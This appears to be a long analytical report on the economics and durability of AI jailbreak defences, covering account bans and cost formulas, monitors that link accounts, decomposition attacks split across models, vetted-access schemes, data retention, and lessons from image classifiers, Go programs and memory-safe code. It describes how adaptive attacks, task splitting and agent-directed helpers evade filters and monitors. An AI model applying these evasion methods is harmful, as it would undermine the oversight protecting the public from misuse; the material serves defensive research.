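Falling back to a weaker model also gives the attacker another target. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 release ran on the fallback model. Those attackers got harmful help, but only from the weaker model.

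## Account limits, identity checks and the choice of a weaker model

The fourth premise of the argument for attacker advantage is that failed attempts carry no penalty. This is true of any system that evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of it. It was also true for Davies and colleagues, who made 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers from accounts that the company had exempted from bans. On an ordinary account, the developer can count the failures and act on them. Anthropic depends on this for Fable 5, aiming to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

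### What bans add to the bill

The simplest defence that keeps records across requests counts the flags on each account and closes the account when it reaches a limit. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a day, whether or not a classifier flags them. Account linking uses shared payment cards, network addresses or timing to identify accounts that belong to one person, so that the developer can close them together. Offline review searches stored traffic in batches for patterns that no single request reveals.

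Suppose an automated search makes 660,000 queries and the classifiers flag half of them. The developer closes an account after 50 flags, and a new account costs $5. The search triggers 330,000 flags and uses up 6,600 accounts, which cost $33,000. The query fees are only about $330, so the bans make the attack about a hundred times as expensive. In general,

total cost = Q × (c + fa ÷ B)

where Q is the number of queries, c the fee for each, f the share that the classifiers flag, a the price of an account and B the number of flags it survives. The account term comes to 5 cents per query here, compared with a fee of a twentieth of a cent.

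The result depends heavily on the assumptions, which are invented apart from the number of queries and the fees:

| Change to the example | Accounts used | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,600 | $33,000 |
| The developer links accounts, so each survives only 5 flags | 66,000 | $330,000 |
| Each account needs a false identity costing $200 | 6,600 | $1,320,000 |
| The attacker buys stolen accounts for 10 cents each | 6,600 | $660 |
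| The classifiers flag only 1 per cent of queries | 132 | $660 |

The defender's advantage disappears if accounts are nearly free. At 5 cents each, the 6,600 accounts would cost no more than the queries, although that many working stolen accounts may be hard to find. An attacker could also buy access from a reseller who spreads each customer's queries over many accounts. Those accounts would still receive the 330,000 flags, so this helps only if the reseller can replace the accounts cheaply or hide the flags among ordinary traffic.

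Triggering fewer flags is harder than the table suggests, because Boundary Point Jailbreaking relies on queries whose results are uncertain. If the classifier flags only one query in 100, each result carries at most 0.08 bits of information instead of one, so the attacker would need about 12 times as many queries to learn the same amount. That would take 8.2 million queries and 1,600 accounts and cost about $12,000 in total, still more than a third of the original bill.

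Bans can also hit honest users. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, like that of Anthropic's final classifier system, someone who sends 1,000 requests a month would take about eight years to collect 50 flags. A business that sends 100,000 would collect them in a month. The developer can avoid this by basing bans on the share of a user's requests that the classifiers flag, which is a thousand times higher for the attacker than for the business. Diluting that share to 0.5 per cent with harmless queries would take the attacker 66 million queries and $33,000 in fees. Virologists and security testers are harder to protect, because their ordinary work may trigger the classifiers all day.

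### Finding one attacker behind many accounts

Attackers often reuse the same material when they switch accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses this to detect attacks. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups similar requests across accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and checks whether they belong to one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99 per cent of traffic.

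Six people who could see the monitor's scores and groupings attacked successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. The team had designed the monitor to catch harmful projects split between accounts, but it also became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated in other sessions. These attempts accumulated because the attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak after switching accounts. An automated search that sends thousands of variations on one request should be even easier to catch, though the team didn't test one.

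The new monitor improved modestly on a standard one. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8 per cent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55 per cent. The gap narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a commercial service probably has a far smaller share of attacks than this test did. Like Claude's self-assessment, the monitor has a false-alarm rate better suited to choosing what to review than to automatic blocking.

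### Fewer safeguards for vetted users

Checking identities makes it harder for attackers to open new accounts. It also lets a developer relax its safeguards for people with a good reason to ask dangerous questions. The same request to exploit a software flaw may be routine from a company testing its own product but alarming from an unverified user.

Exemptions in Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, depend on the user's field. At launch, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Access has since widened, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply for the newer model through verification programmes.

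OpenAI calls its current trusted-access scheme Daybreak. The lower tier, Blue, reduces cybersecurity refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Users need the higher tier, Red, to get fewer of these refusals on Astra. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the identity and use-case checks won't prevent all misuse, and approved users still face some safeguards.

These checks are a burden for legitimate users. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, a physical security key and a verified identity. The identity check includes government ID (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). Daybreak is closed to under-18s and unavailable in some regions, and support staff can't overturn a failed check or explain in detail why it failed. OpenAI also removed some Blue users' access through a technical error and told them to reapply.

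Vetting also gives AI companies power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A small security firm that fails the checks may have weaker models than its competitors and the attackers its clients face.

Vetted accounts are also attractive to thieves because they come with fewer safeguards. A thief can't copy the passkey on a physical security key, but can copy the API keys that software uses, which are strings of text. OpenAI therefore accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, only from network addresses on an approved list. These measures don't stop a vetted user from misusing the model.

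### The privacy objection

A developer can count flags without keeping anyone's conversations, but needs the text to recognise one attack spread over many requests. Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic deleted their data immediately, but in June 2026 the company began requiring 30 days' retention for Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. Stolen business credentials are another reason to keep conversations, because the developer may notice the theft only from a change in how the account is used.

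To limit the intrusion, Anthropic blocks its staff from reading the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These safeguards didn't satisfy many companies in regulated industries. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

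Less than three months later, Anthropic announced a compromise, which it explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system with a similar aim.

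This arrangement should work well against a thief using a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to know about the theft. It is weaker when the customer is the attacker, since the warning goes to the person it is about. Linking accounts at different companies may also be harder if each company holds its own records. The interim arrangement gives up much of the protection that Anthropic introduced retention to provide.

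### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Banning accounts for failed attempts does little against an attacker whose requests look harmless. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied attackers who give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model with poor safeguards. In one test, the goal was to produce code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone completed none of the tasks and Llama 2 70B alone completed about 3 per cent, but together they completed 43 per cent. Replacing either model with a better one generally raised the success rate. Opus answered only harmless requests, so training it to refuse harmful ones more reliably wouldn't have helped.

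*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and safety-trained models refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3 per cent correctly when asked directly, 18.7 per cent with the best of four ordinary jailbreaks, and 50.6 per cent when the questions were split. Some of these correct answers were guesses, but the difference between the methods is large.

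The attacker made at most 12 calls to GPT-5 per question. Sending each call from a separate $5 account would cost $60, so the account prices that add $33,000 to an automated search barely affect this attack. If all 12 calls come from one account, the developer has a better chance of detecting the attack. Brown and colleagues stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and asked a language model to judge them together. With one model as judge, the chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one rose from 71 to 86 per cent. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless questions.

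Splitting also works for agents. In the 2026 monitoring study, Brown and colleagues tested an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult hacking exercises. It solved none alone, but it solved 37 to 40 per cent when it directed helpers running on GPT-5.2, which were given only ordinary-looking engineering tasks. A standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

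Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculated how well any monitor could do if it can't tell which accounts belong together. Suppose an attack needs three pieces of code, and for each attack request there are 10, 20 and 40 honest requests for the same pieces. The monitor can stop the attack by blocking every request for the rarest piece, which also blocks 10 honest ones. If it can afford to block only one honest request on average, it can do this a tenth of the time, and the attack succeeds the other nine-tenths. For a set of tasks, the lowest possible success rate is

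1 − B ÷ D

where B is the number of honest requests the monitor can afford to block and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The rate can't fall below zero.

The defender does much better if honest users are regulars and the attacker is always a newcomer. In the study's data, an ideal monitor could then stop every attack by refusing 0.8 per cent of the honest requests for the same pieces, compared with 17.5 per cent if everyone was new. But this works only if the attacker gets one attempt. The attack succeeded 37 per cent of the time with two attempts and 92 per cent with 16.

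Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks, allowing each to refuse up to 1 per cent of the honest requests for the same pieces and up to 0.5 per cent of other traffic. Every policy either let through nearly all the attacks or exceeded one of these limits. One of the policies was *TwinGate* (2026), an earlier defence that two of the researchers had helped to design for untraceable traffic.

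These results are much worse for defenders than those for the monitor that grouped similar requests, mainly because the tests differed. Sun and colleagues included more than 11,000 honest requests for exactly the pieces the attackers wanted, while the earlier test used general coding and web traffic. Real traffic probably falls between the two, depending on how common requests for those pieces are. Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker can always get another unlinkable identity. Identity checks and expensive accounts could change that, but they would have to cover ordinary-looking requests too, and so far more people than Daybreak checks.

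### Moving to a less protected model

An attacker banned by one developer can still use another company's models. If several models can do a task, the attacker can choose whichever is cheapest to misuse. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for an average of $58 each, so an attacker whose task Grok can handle has no reason to spend $14,200 or more jailbreaking Fable 5. Raising the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 to $1 million would keep Anthropic from being involved, but it would not make the task any harder.

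A capability gap changes this calculation. Suppose a jailbreak of the strongest model costs $20,000 and the model then does the task on the first try. An open-weight model costs nothing to jailbreak, but each run costs $50. If it succeeds once in 100 runs, the average cost per success is $5,000, and the open-weight model is cheaper. If it succeeds once in 1,000 runs, the average is $50,000, and the strong model is cheaper. If it never succeeds, it can't replace the strong model at any price. The attacker also needs a way to recognise a successful run. Someone looking for a software exploit can test each result on a computer, but someone following a biological procedure may need weeks in a laboratory.

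Switching to a weaker model also becomes less attractive when an attacker has many tasks. If the $20,000 jailbreak works on 100 of them, it costs $200 per task, less than the $5,000 for the open-weight model. Quick bans and fixes prevent this reuse, so they matter even when they come too late to stop the first use.

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 concerned the same question. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak Amazon had found was narrow and gave no more help than other public models. The newsletter's previous issue, *AISN #75*, argues on the other side that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5 carries a similar risk if people can easily jailbreak its safeguards. Anthropic's tests of weaker models supported its view of that jailbreak, but the argument in *AISN #75* would apply to a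 broader jailbreak that released abilities only Mythos-class models have.

A weaker model's limits offer less protection when an attacker can split a task between it and a stronger model. GPT-OSS-120B failed every hacking exercise on its own, so an attacker would normally have to jailbreak a stronger model. But when it delegated parts of the work to GPT-5.2, it solved more than a third of the exercises, using only requests that looked harmless. A leading model's safeguards therefore protect best when weaker models cannot do the task and its difficult parts are recognisably dangerous on their own.

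## Whether defensive advantages lasted in earlier security contests

The fifth premise of the argument for attacker advantage is that an attacker can reuse a successful attack. Attacks and defences are both more valuable the longer they keep working. Developers have defended chatbots against jailbreaks for only a few years, but there are longer records of similar contests over image classifiers, Go-playing programs and memory errors in ordinary software.

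### Image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, a classifier may label a photograph a truck when any person would still see a cat. By 2017 researchers had made little progress in getting classifiers to label such images correctly, so several groups built detectors to reject them instead.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors and beat them all. One caught 98.5 per cent of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored the detector. When Carlini and Wagner took the detector into account, every attack succeeded, and the images needed only about 10 per cent more alteration than before. On colour photographs the increase was less than 5 per cent.

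Their attack starts with an image x and searches for an altered image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′)

The first term measures how much the image has changed. The second, ℓ(x′), is large until the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two. To beat a detector, the attacker rewrites ℓ so that it also stays large while the detector flags the image. The same search then finds images that fool both the classifier and the detector. Choosing ℓ takes skill, and the obvious choice often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

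*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences, including detectors, gave little more protection than each gave alone, and that attacks tuned to one defence often worked on others. Shared weaknesses also limit layered filters around a language model.

Many later defences worked by disrupting the gradients that attackers follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that were meant to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on this effect, and the paper presented ways round it. These defences had only made the altered images that fooled the classifiers harder to find. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a telltale sign of such a defence is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. White-box attackers have more information, which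 should never make their job harder, so the white-box attack must have been badly designed.

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually tried adaptive attacks on it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past thirteen recent defences whose inventors had done so. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. This gave defenders some advantage, because an expert would have to spend time breaking each new defence. Coding agents that write and improve their own attack programs have since made that advantage less reliable.

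Adversarial training has lasted better. In a standard test on small colour photographs, the attacker may change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Among the models that *Auto-ART* (2026) examined, a 2020 baseline labelled 43.21 per cent of attacked images correctly. The best model, from 2023, labelled 70.69 per cent correctly, which is real progress but still leaves more than a quarter of the images mislabelled.

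This robustness also came with lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench* (2026), adversarially trained models labelled 82 to 94 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.44 per cent for an ordinary model, so they made at least ten times as many mistakes. Differences in model design explain some of that gap, but a substantial gap remained when *VanillaBench* compared models with the same architecture. Howe and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy in most of their tests on language classifiers, so it may not apply to the filters around a chatbot.

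### Superhuman Go programs

Go should be easier to defend than image recognition. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary strength to become robust.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo with a cyclic attack, which exploits the program's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a ring. One of the researchers learned the attack and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained on.

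Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against attackers who could query a program's network but not see its weights:

- **Training on known positions.** KataGo's developer had added examples of the cyclic attack to the program's training games.
- **Repeated adversarial training.** Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo learned to resist it.
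- **A new architecture.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

All three lost to newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of the compute used for the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Known positions | 92% | 8% |
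| Nine rounds of training | 90% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | not given |

The amount of search the programs did before each move varied between these tests, so the win rates don't rank the defences.

The result most relevant to language models came from changing the architecture. KataGo's developer had suspected that the convolutional network caused the weakness, and switching to a transformer was a fair test of that idea. The transformer reached the level of top human players but still lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is the training method, in which a program learns only by playing copies of itself.

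The fixes made by KataGo's developer each held for only a few months. The developer added the first in December 2022, and an adapted attacker won 47 per cent of its games against a version from May 2023. A version from December 2023 lost 91 per cent of its games to a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The developer added examples of the newer attacks in February 2024, but a version from May 2024 lost 56 per cent of its games to another cyclic attack, even with very deep search.

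Stopping a known attack was much easier than stopping every possible attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, but there was always another variant to find. People can hardly tell the variants apart and defend against all of them in the same way, whereas KataGo seems to have learned a separate response to each.

More search before each move gave KataGo some protection. One attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the version that had been through nine rounds of training, but only 4 per cent when that version searched eight times as deeply. At lower levels of search, quadrupling the search slightly more than quadrupled the compute needed to train the attacker, so the defender gained only a slight advantage. The attacker needed more compute mainly because each practice game took longer, and Howe and colleagues'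 larger language models were harder to attack for a similar reason.

### Memory errors in software

If a C program sets aside space for 64 characters, a user sends 80, and the program doesn't check the length, the last 16 overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may take control of the computer. Another common error is using a block of memory after the program has released it for other purposes.

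For decades, developers left these errors in place and tried to make them harder to exploit:

| Defence | How it works | How attackers got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | The program stores a secret value next to vital data and stops if the value changes | Learn the secret value, or corrupt a different part of memory |
| Non-executable memory | The processor blocks anything stored as data from running | Reuse fragments of code already in the program |
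| Address randomisation | The system moves the program's parts to unpredictable places | Get the program to reveal one address and work out the others |

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) describes how new defences affected a group that developed exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Before 2007 the group mostly attacked the stack, an orderly region of memory that is relatively easy to corrupt. Software companies responded with canaries and address randomisation for the stack, and the group moved to the heap, which is more complicated but had fewer protections. Its output of memory exploits did not fall, and each one took no longer to develop.

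Memory-safe programming languages prevent the errors instead. Before a program runs, Rust, for example, rejects most code that could misuse memory. If it can't check the length of data beforehand, it does so while the program runs. Google has been writing a growing share of its new Android code in Rust. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and to fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to less than 20 per cent in 2025.

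Vander Stoep (2025) estimates in *Rust in Android* that Android's older C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Google has found one in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. The Rust estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw, but even the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range would be about one per million lines. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code.

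That one flaw was in code marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of Rust's checks. Google caught it before release, and one of Android's older defences would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. Measures that make flaws harder to exploit are still useful when only a few flaws remain.

Rust also seems to save Google money, which defences rarely do. Vander Stoep reports that changes written in Rust spend about 25 per cent less time in review than those in C++, and that Google has to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. Rust can't generally prevent mistakes in a program's logic, however. Of the 127 exploits that Ablon and Bogart analysed in detail, about two-thirds used memory errors, but 28 per cent used logic mistakes.

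### Apple's memory tags

Nobody can quickly rewrite all the old C code, so Apple has tried to protect it with hardware. *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a system in the iPhone 17 that gives each block of memory a secret tag and lets a program use the block only if it supplies the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a program that writes past the end of a block crashes. The tag changes when the block is reused, which stops the program from using an outdated reference. An overflow that stays within one block can still succeed.

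Apple designed its chips from the start to prevent attackers from discovering the tags through tiny timing differences, the method researchers used to beat a similar system on Google's Pixel phones. Apple's own team also attacked the design from 2020 to 2025. They tried to rebuild six exploit chains (sequences of attacks) that had worked on real iPhones, and failed each time, even when they substituted new flaws. Before tagging, an attacker who lost one flaw could often swap in another and keep the rest of the chain. Apple reports that attackers now usually have to start again, so they can reuse much less of a successful attack.

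The system has not stopped every attack. The security company Calif found two flaws it could exploit in April 2026 and had a working attack on a Mac with the same protection by 1 May, less than a week later. Calif used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to help find the flaws and develop the attack. Apple's fixes were available by late July, according to *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026).

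Comparing five years of defensive work with a week of attack is unfair to the defenders. The tags protect every new device against a range of attacks. Calif's attack required an account on the Mac, whereas the most dangerous spyware breaks into phones remotely. The one-week figure also excludes the experts' years of experience and the cost of developing the AI model.

Rust removed weaknesses, while the failed image defences only made them harder to find. If a defence makes finding a flaw take ten times longer, an AI system that searches ten times faster cancels that advantage. Faster searching doesn't help if the flaw no longer exists. Apple's tags are in between, because they make most memory errors useless to attackers but leave a few that work.

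Making weaknesses harder to find can still be worthwhile if attackers have little access. Most of the failed image defences faced attackers who could see the model's weights, which people attacking a closed language model can't do.

### How long a secret flaw survives

Ablon and Bogart also measured how long zero-day exploits kept working, using data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years, from the flaw's discovery until it became public. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

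The risk that outsiders would discover a flaw stayed roughly constant as it aged. Ablon and Bogart therefore model the chance that a flaw is still secret after t years as

S(t) = e^(−0.145t)

The average life is 1 ÷ 0.145, or 6.9 years, and the chance of surviving five years is about 48 per cent.

Developing an exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had found the flaw. Ablon and Bogart put the labour cost, including the search, at about $30,000. An attacker who used the exploit once a month for 6.9 years would pay about $360 per use. This figure excludes failed searches and the work of keeping the exploit compatible with new software, but it shows how much reuse can lower the cost per use.

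In a typical year, other people found and disclosed only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the group's stockpile. This fits Rescorla's argument that defenders who search for flaws do little to deprive attackers of them. But the figures come from one group and from a time before AI could search for flaws. If attackers and defenders now use similar models, they will probably find the same flaws more often, and flaws will stay secret for less time.

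A jailbreak of a commercial model should stop working much sooner than a zero-day. An attacker can use a zero-day on a victim's computer without the software company ever seeing it, but has to send a jailbreak to the developer's machines, where the developer may log it. The developer can also update the model for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install a fix. Flaws that the group bought from outsiders survived only 1.4 years on average, possibly because more people knew about them. Widely shared jailbreaks may stop working sooner for the same reason.

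None of this helps with open-weight models. A jailbreak of a downloaded copy is like the flaws Ablon and Bogart call "immortal", which remain in products their makers no longer update.

### Where language models differ

Rust can enforce memory safety because memory safety has an exact definition. A program may use only the memory set aside for it, and only until it releases that memory, so software can check the rule without knowing what the program is for. Harmful requests have no comparable definition, since the same words may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. The nearest equivalent to memory safety is the separation of instructions from data, because a rule about where text came from is easier to state. However, this separation offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

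Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models are harder to defend than image classifiers. Researchers could define a successful attack on an image classifier as a small change to the image that produced the wrong label. A jailbreak can use any prompt, and researchers often rely on another language model to judge whether the answer is harmful. A defence whose filter is a model similar to the judge may score almost perfectly only because the two make the same mistakes.

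Fixes are also less dependable in language models than in ordinary software. When a programmer corrects a missing length check, that error is gone however many times an attacker tries it. Training a language model on a jailbreak only makes the jailbreak less likely to work. If training cuts the success rate from 50 per cent to 2 per cent, an attacker still has an even chance of success within 35 attempts. Similarly, Go-playing programs trained against particular attackers kept losing a few per cent of their games to those attackers.

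Rando and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may be easier to defend than image classifiers, because a classifier has to label every picture correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain kinds of answer, whatever the prompt. A chatbot can also refuse a doubtful request, and its developer can close the account of someone who keeps trying, whereas KataGo had to play every game to the end. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs might do better if they could update themselves while an attacker was still learning to beat them. The developer of a commercial model can already do something similar by retraining its filters on the attacks in its logs.

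## How jailbreak defences have held up since 2023

The earliest defences for chatbots were extra instructions in the prompt. Around the release of GPT-3.5, developers found that a line such as "browsing: disable" could sometimes stop a model giving away information, and attackers quickly learned to cancel it with a line of their own. Researchers have since published more elaborate defences, many of which seemed to stop nearly every attack. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually tested these defences on old jailbreaks or general-purpose attack programs, neither of which is tailored to the defence being tested.

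### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed adaptive attacks for twelve published defences. In each attack, the attacker repeatedly tries a batch of prompts, scores the results and uses the most promising prompts to produce the next batch.

The team ran the loop in four ways. The first used gradients, which need white-box access and are still unreliable on text. The second trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for those that came closest to working. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the best prompts so far. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. For each defence, the team chose the methods that seemed most likely to beat it.

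| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
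| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | beaten in every case |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers, as a group, succeeded on every test.

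The two partial exceptions, PIGuard and MELON, also had serious weaknesses. PIGuard, a filter, still let most attacks through, and the filters as a group flagged more harmless text than the other defences did. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the text it is reading probably contains an injected command. The search got past this check 76 per cent of the time without using any knowledge of it. An attacker who knew the design soon found text that made the model act differently in the second run, which raised the rate to 95 per cent. Most of MELON's remaining protection therefore depended on attackers not knowing its design, which is public.

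The study is less informative about jailbreaks than its headline result suggests. It tested ten of the twelve defences against prompt injection and only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against requests for harmful help. Most of the filters were small, and the search attack could read their confidence scores, which a commercial service can hide. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They showed that a low success rate from fixed attacks is not reliable evidence that a defence works, but left open how much effort a defence adds for an attacker.

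### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading AI systems since November 2023, has measured how much working time it takes to find a jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks got the models to comply at similar rates.

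That is roughly a fortyfold rise, but from a very low base. At $200 an hour, the cost of the expert's time would have risen from about $33 to $1,400. A novice would need far longer, as AISI points out, but seven hours is a small delay for a skilled group already planning months of laboratory work. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in each system it had tested.

Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and Davies, who works on the institute's attacks, calls time "a pretty rough metric". The figure also comes from one of the best-defended domains. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak a single model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Some harmful requests did not require a jailbreak.

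AISI suggests two reasons for the differences between domains. Some monitors look for only one kind of misuse, so they give no protection against the rest. Developers can also block a subject more easily when it has few harmless uses, because a strict filter will annoy fewer people. Biological weapons fit that description better than cybersecurity, since defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions about software.

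### Tests in 2026

Cybersecurity safeguards seem to have improved since then. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. It worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

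Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies's team had needed outside biology, although the model was different. It is slightly less than the seven hours from the earlier comparison, but safeguards may still have improved, because Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. If both sides improve at the same rate, the time to a jailbreak stays the same, even though an attacker using last year's methods would now take much longer.

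Claude Fable 5 did better in testing before its release in June. Testers from the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. This is the strongest result for a deployed system so far, but the total can't be compared with AISI's times to jailbreak, because it combines the hours of testers with different skills and they had not yet found a universal jailbreak.

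In November 2026, Gray Swan ran a public competition against 24 models. Attackers succeeded on 0.3 per cent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If attempts were independent, an average participant would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once after about 231 attempts against Terra and six against Nemotron. Both figures use a low standard for success, since a successful attack need not be a universal jailbreak.

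Gray Swan's separate benchmarks don't show biology as the better-defended domain. GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 2.9 per cent of biological attempts, about twice its chemical rate, and Gemini 4 Neon failed on 6.2 per cent, slightly above its chemical rate. The requests may have differed in difficulty, so these results don't contradict AISI's, but a ranking of domains from one set of tests may not carry over to another.

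A system that stops most attackers may also offer little resistance to the rest, which an average can hide. In Gray Swan's totals for 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever broke a model, but those who did averaged 133 successes each.

### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software blogger whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

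The order followed the Amazon researchers' report on their jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read a copy from Anthropic and described it to *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Willison. She said Fable 5 refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code. The researchers then carried out further steps by hand. Moussouris, who said Anthropic wasn't paying her, called this "the model working as intended".

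Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the classifier that now blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also raises more false alarms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

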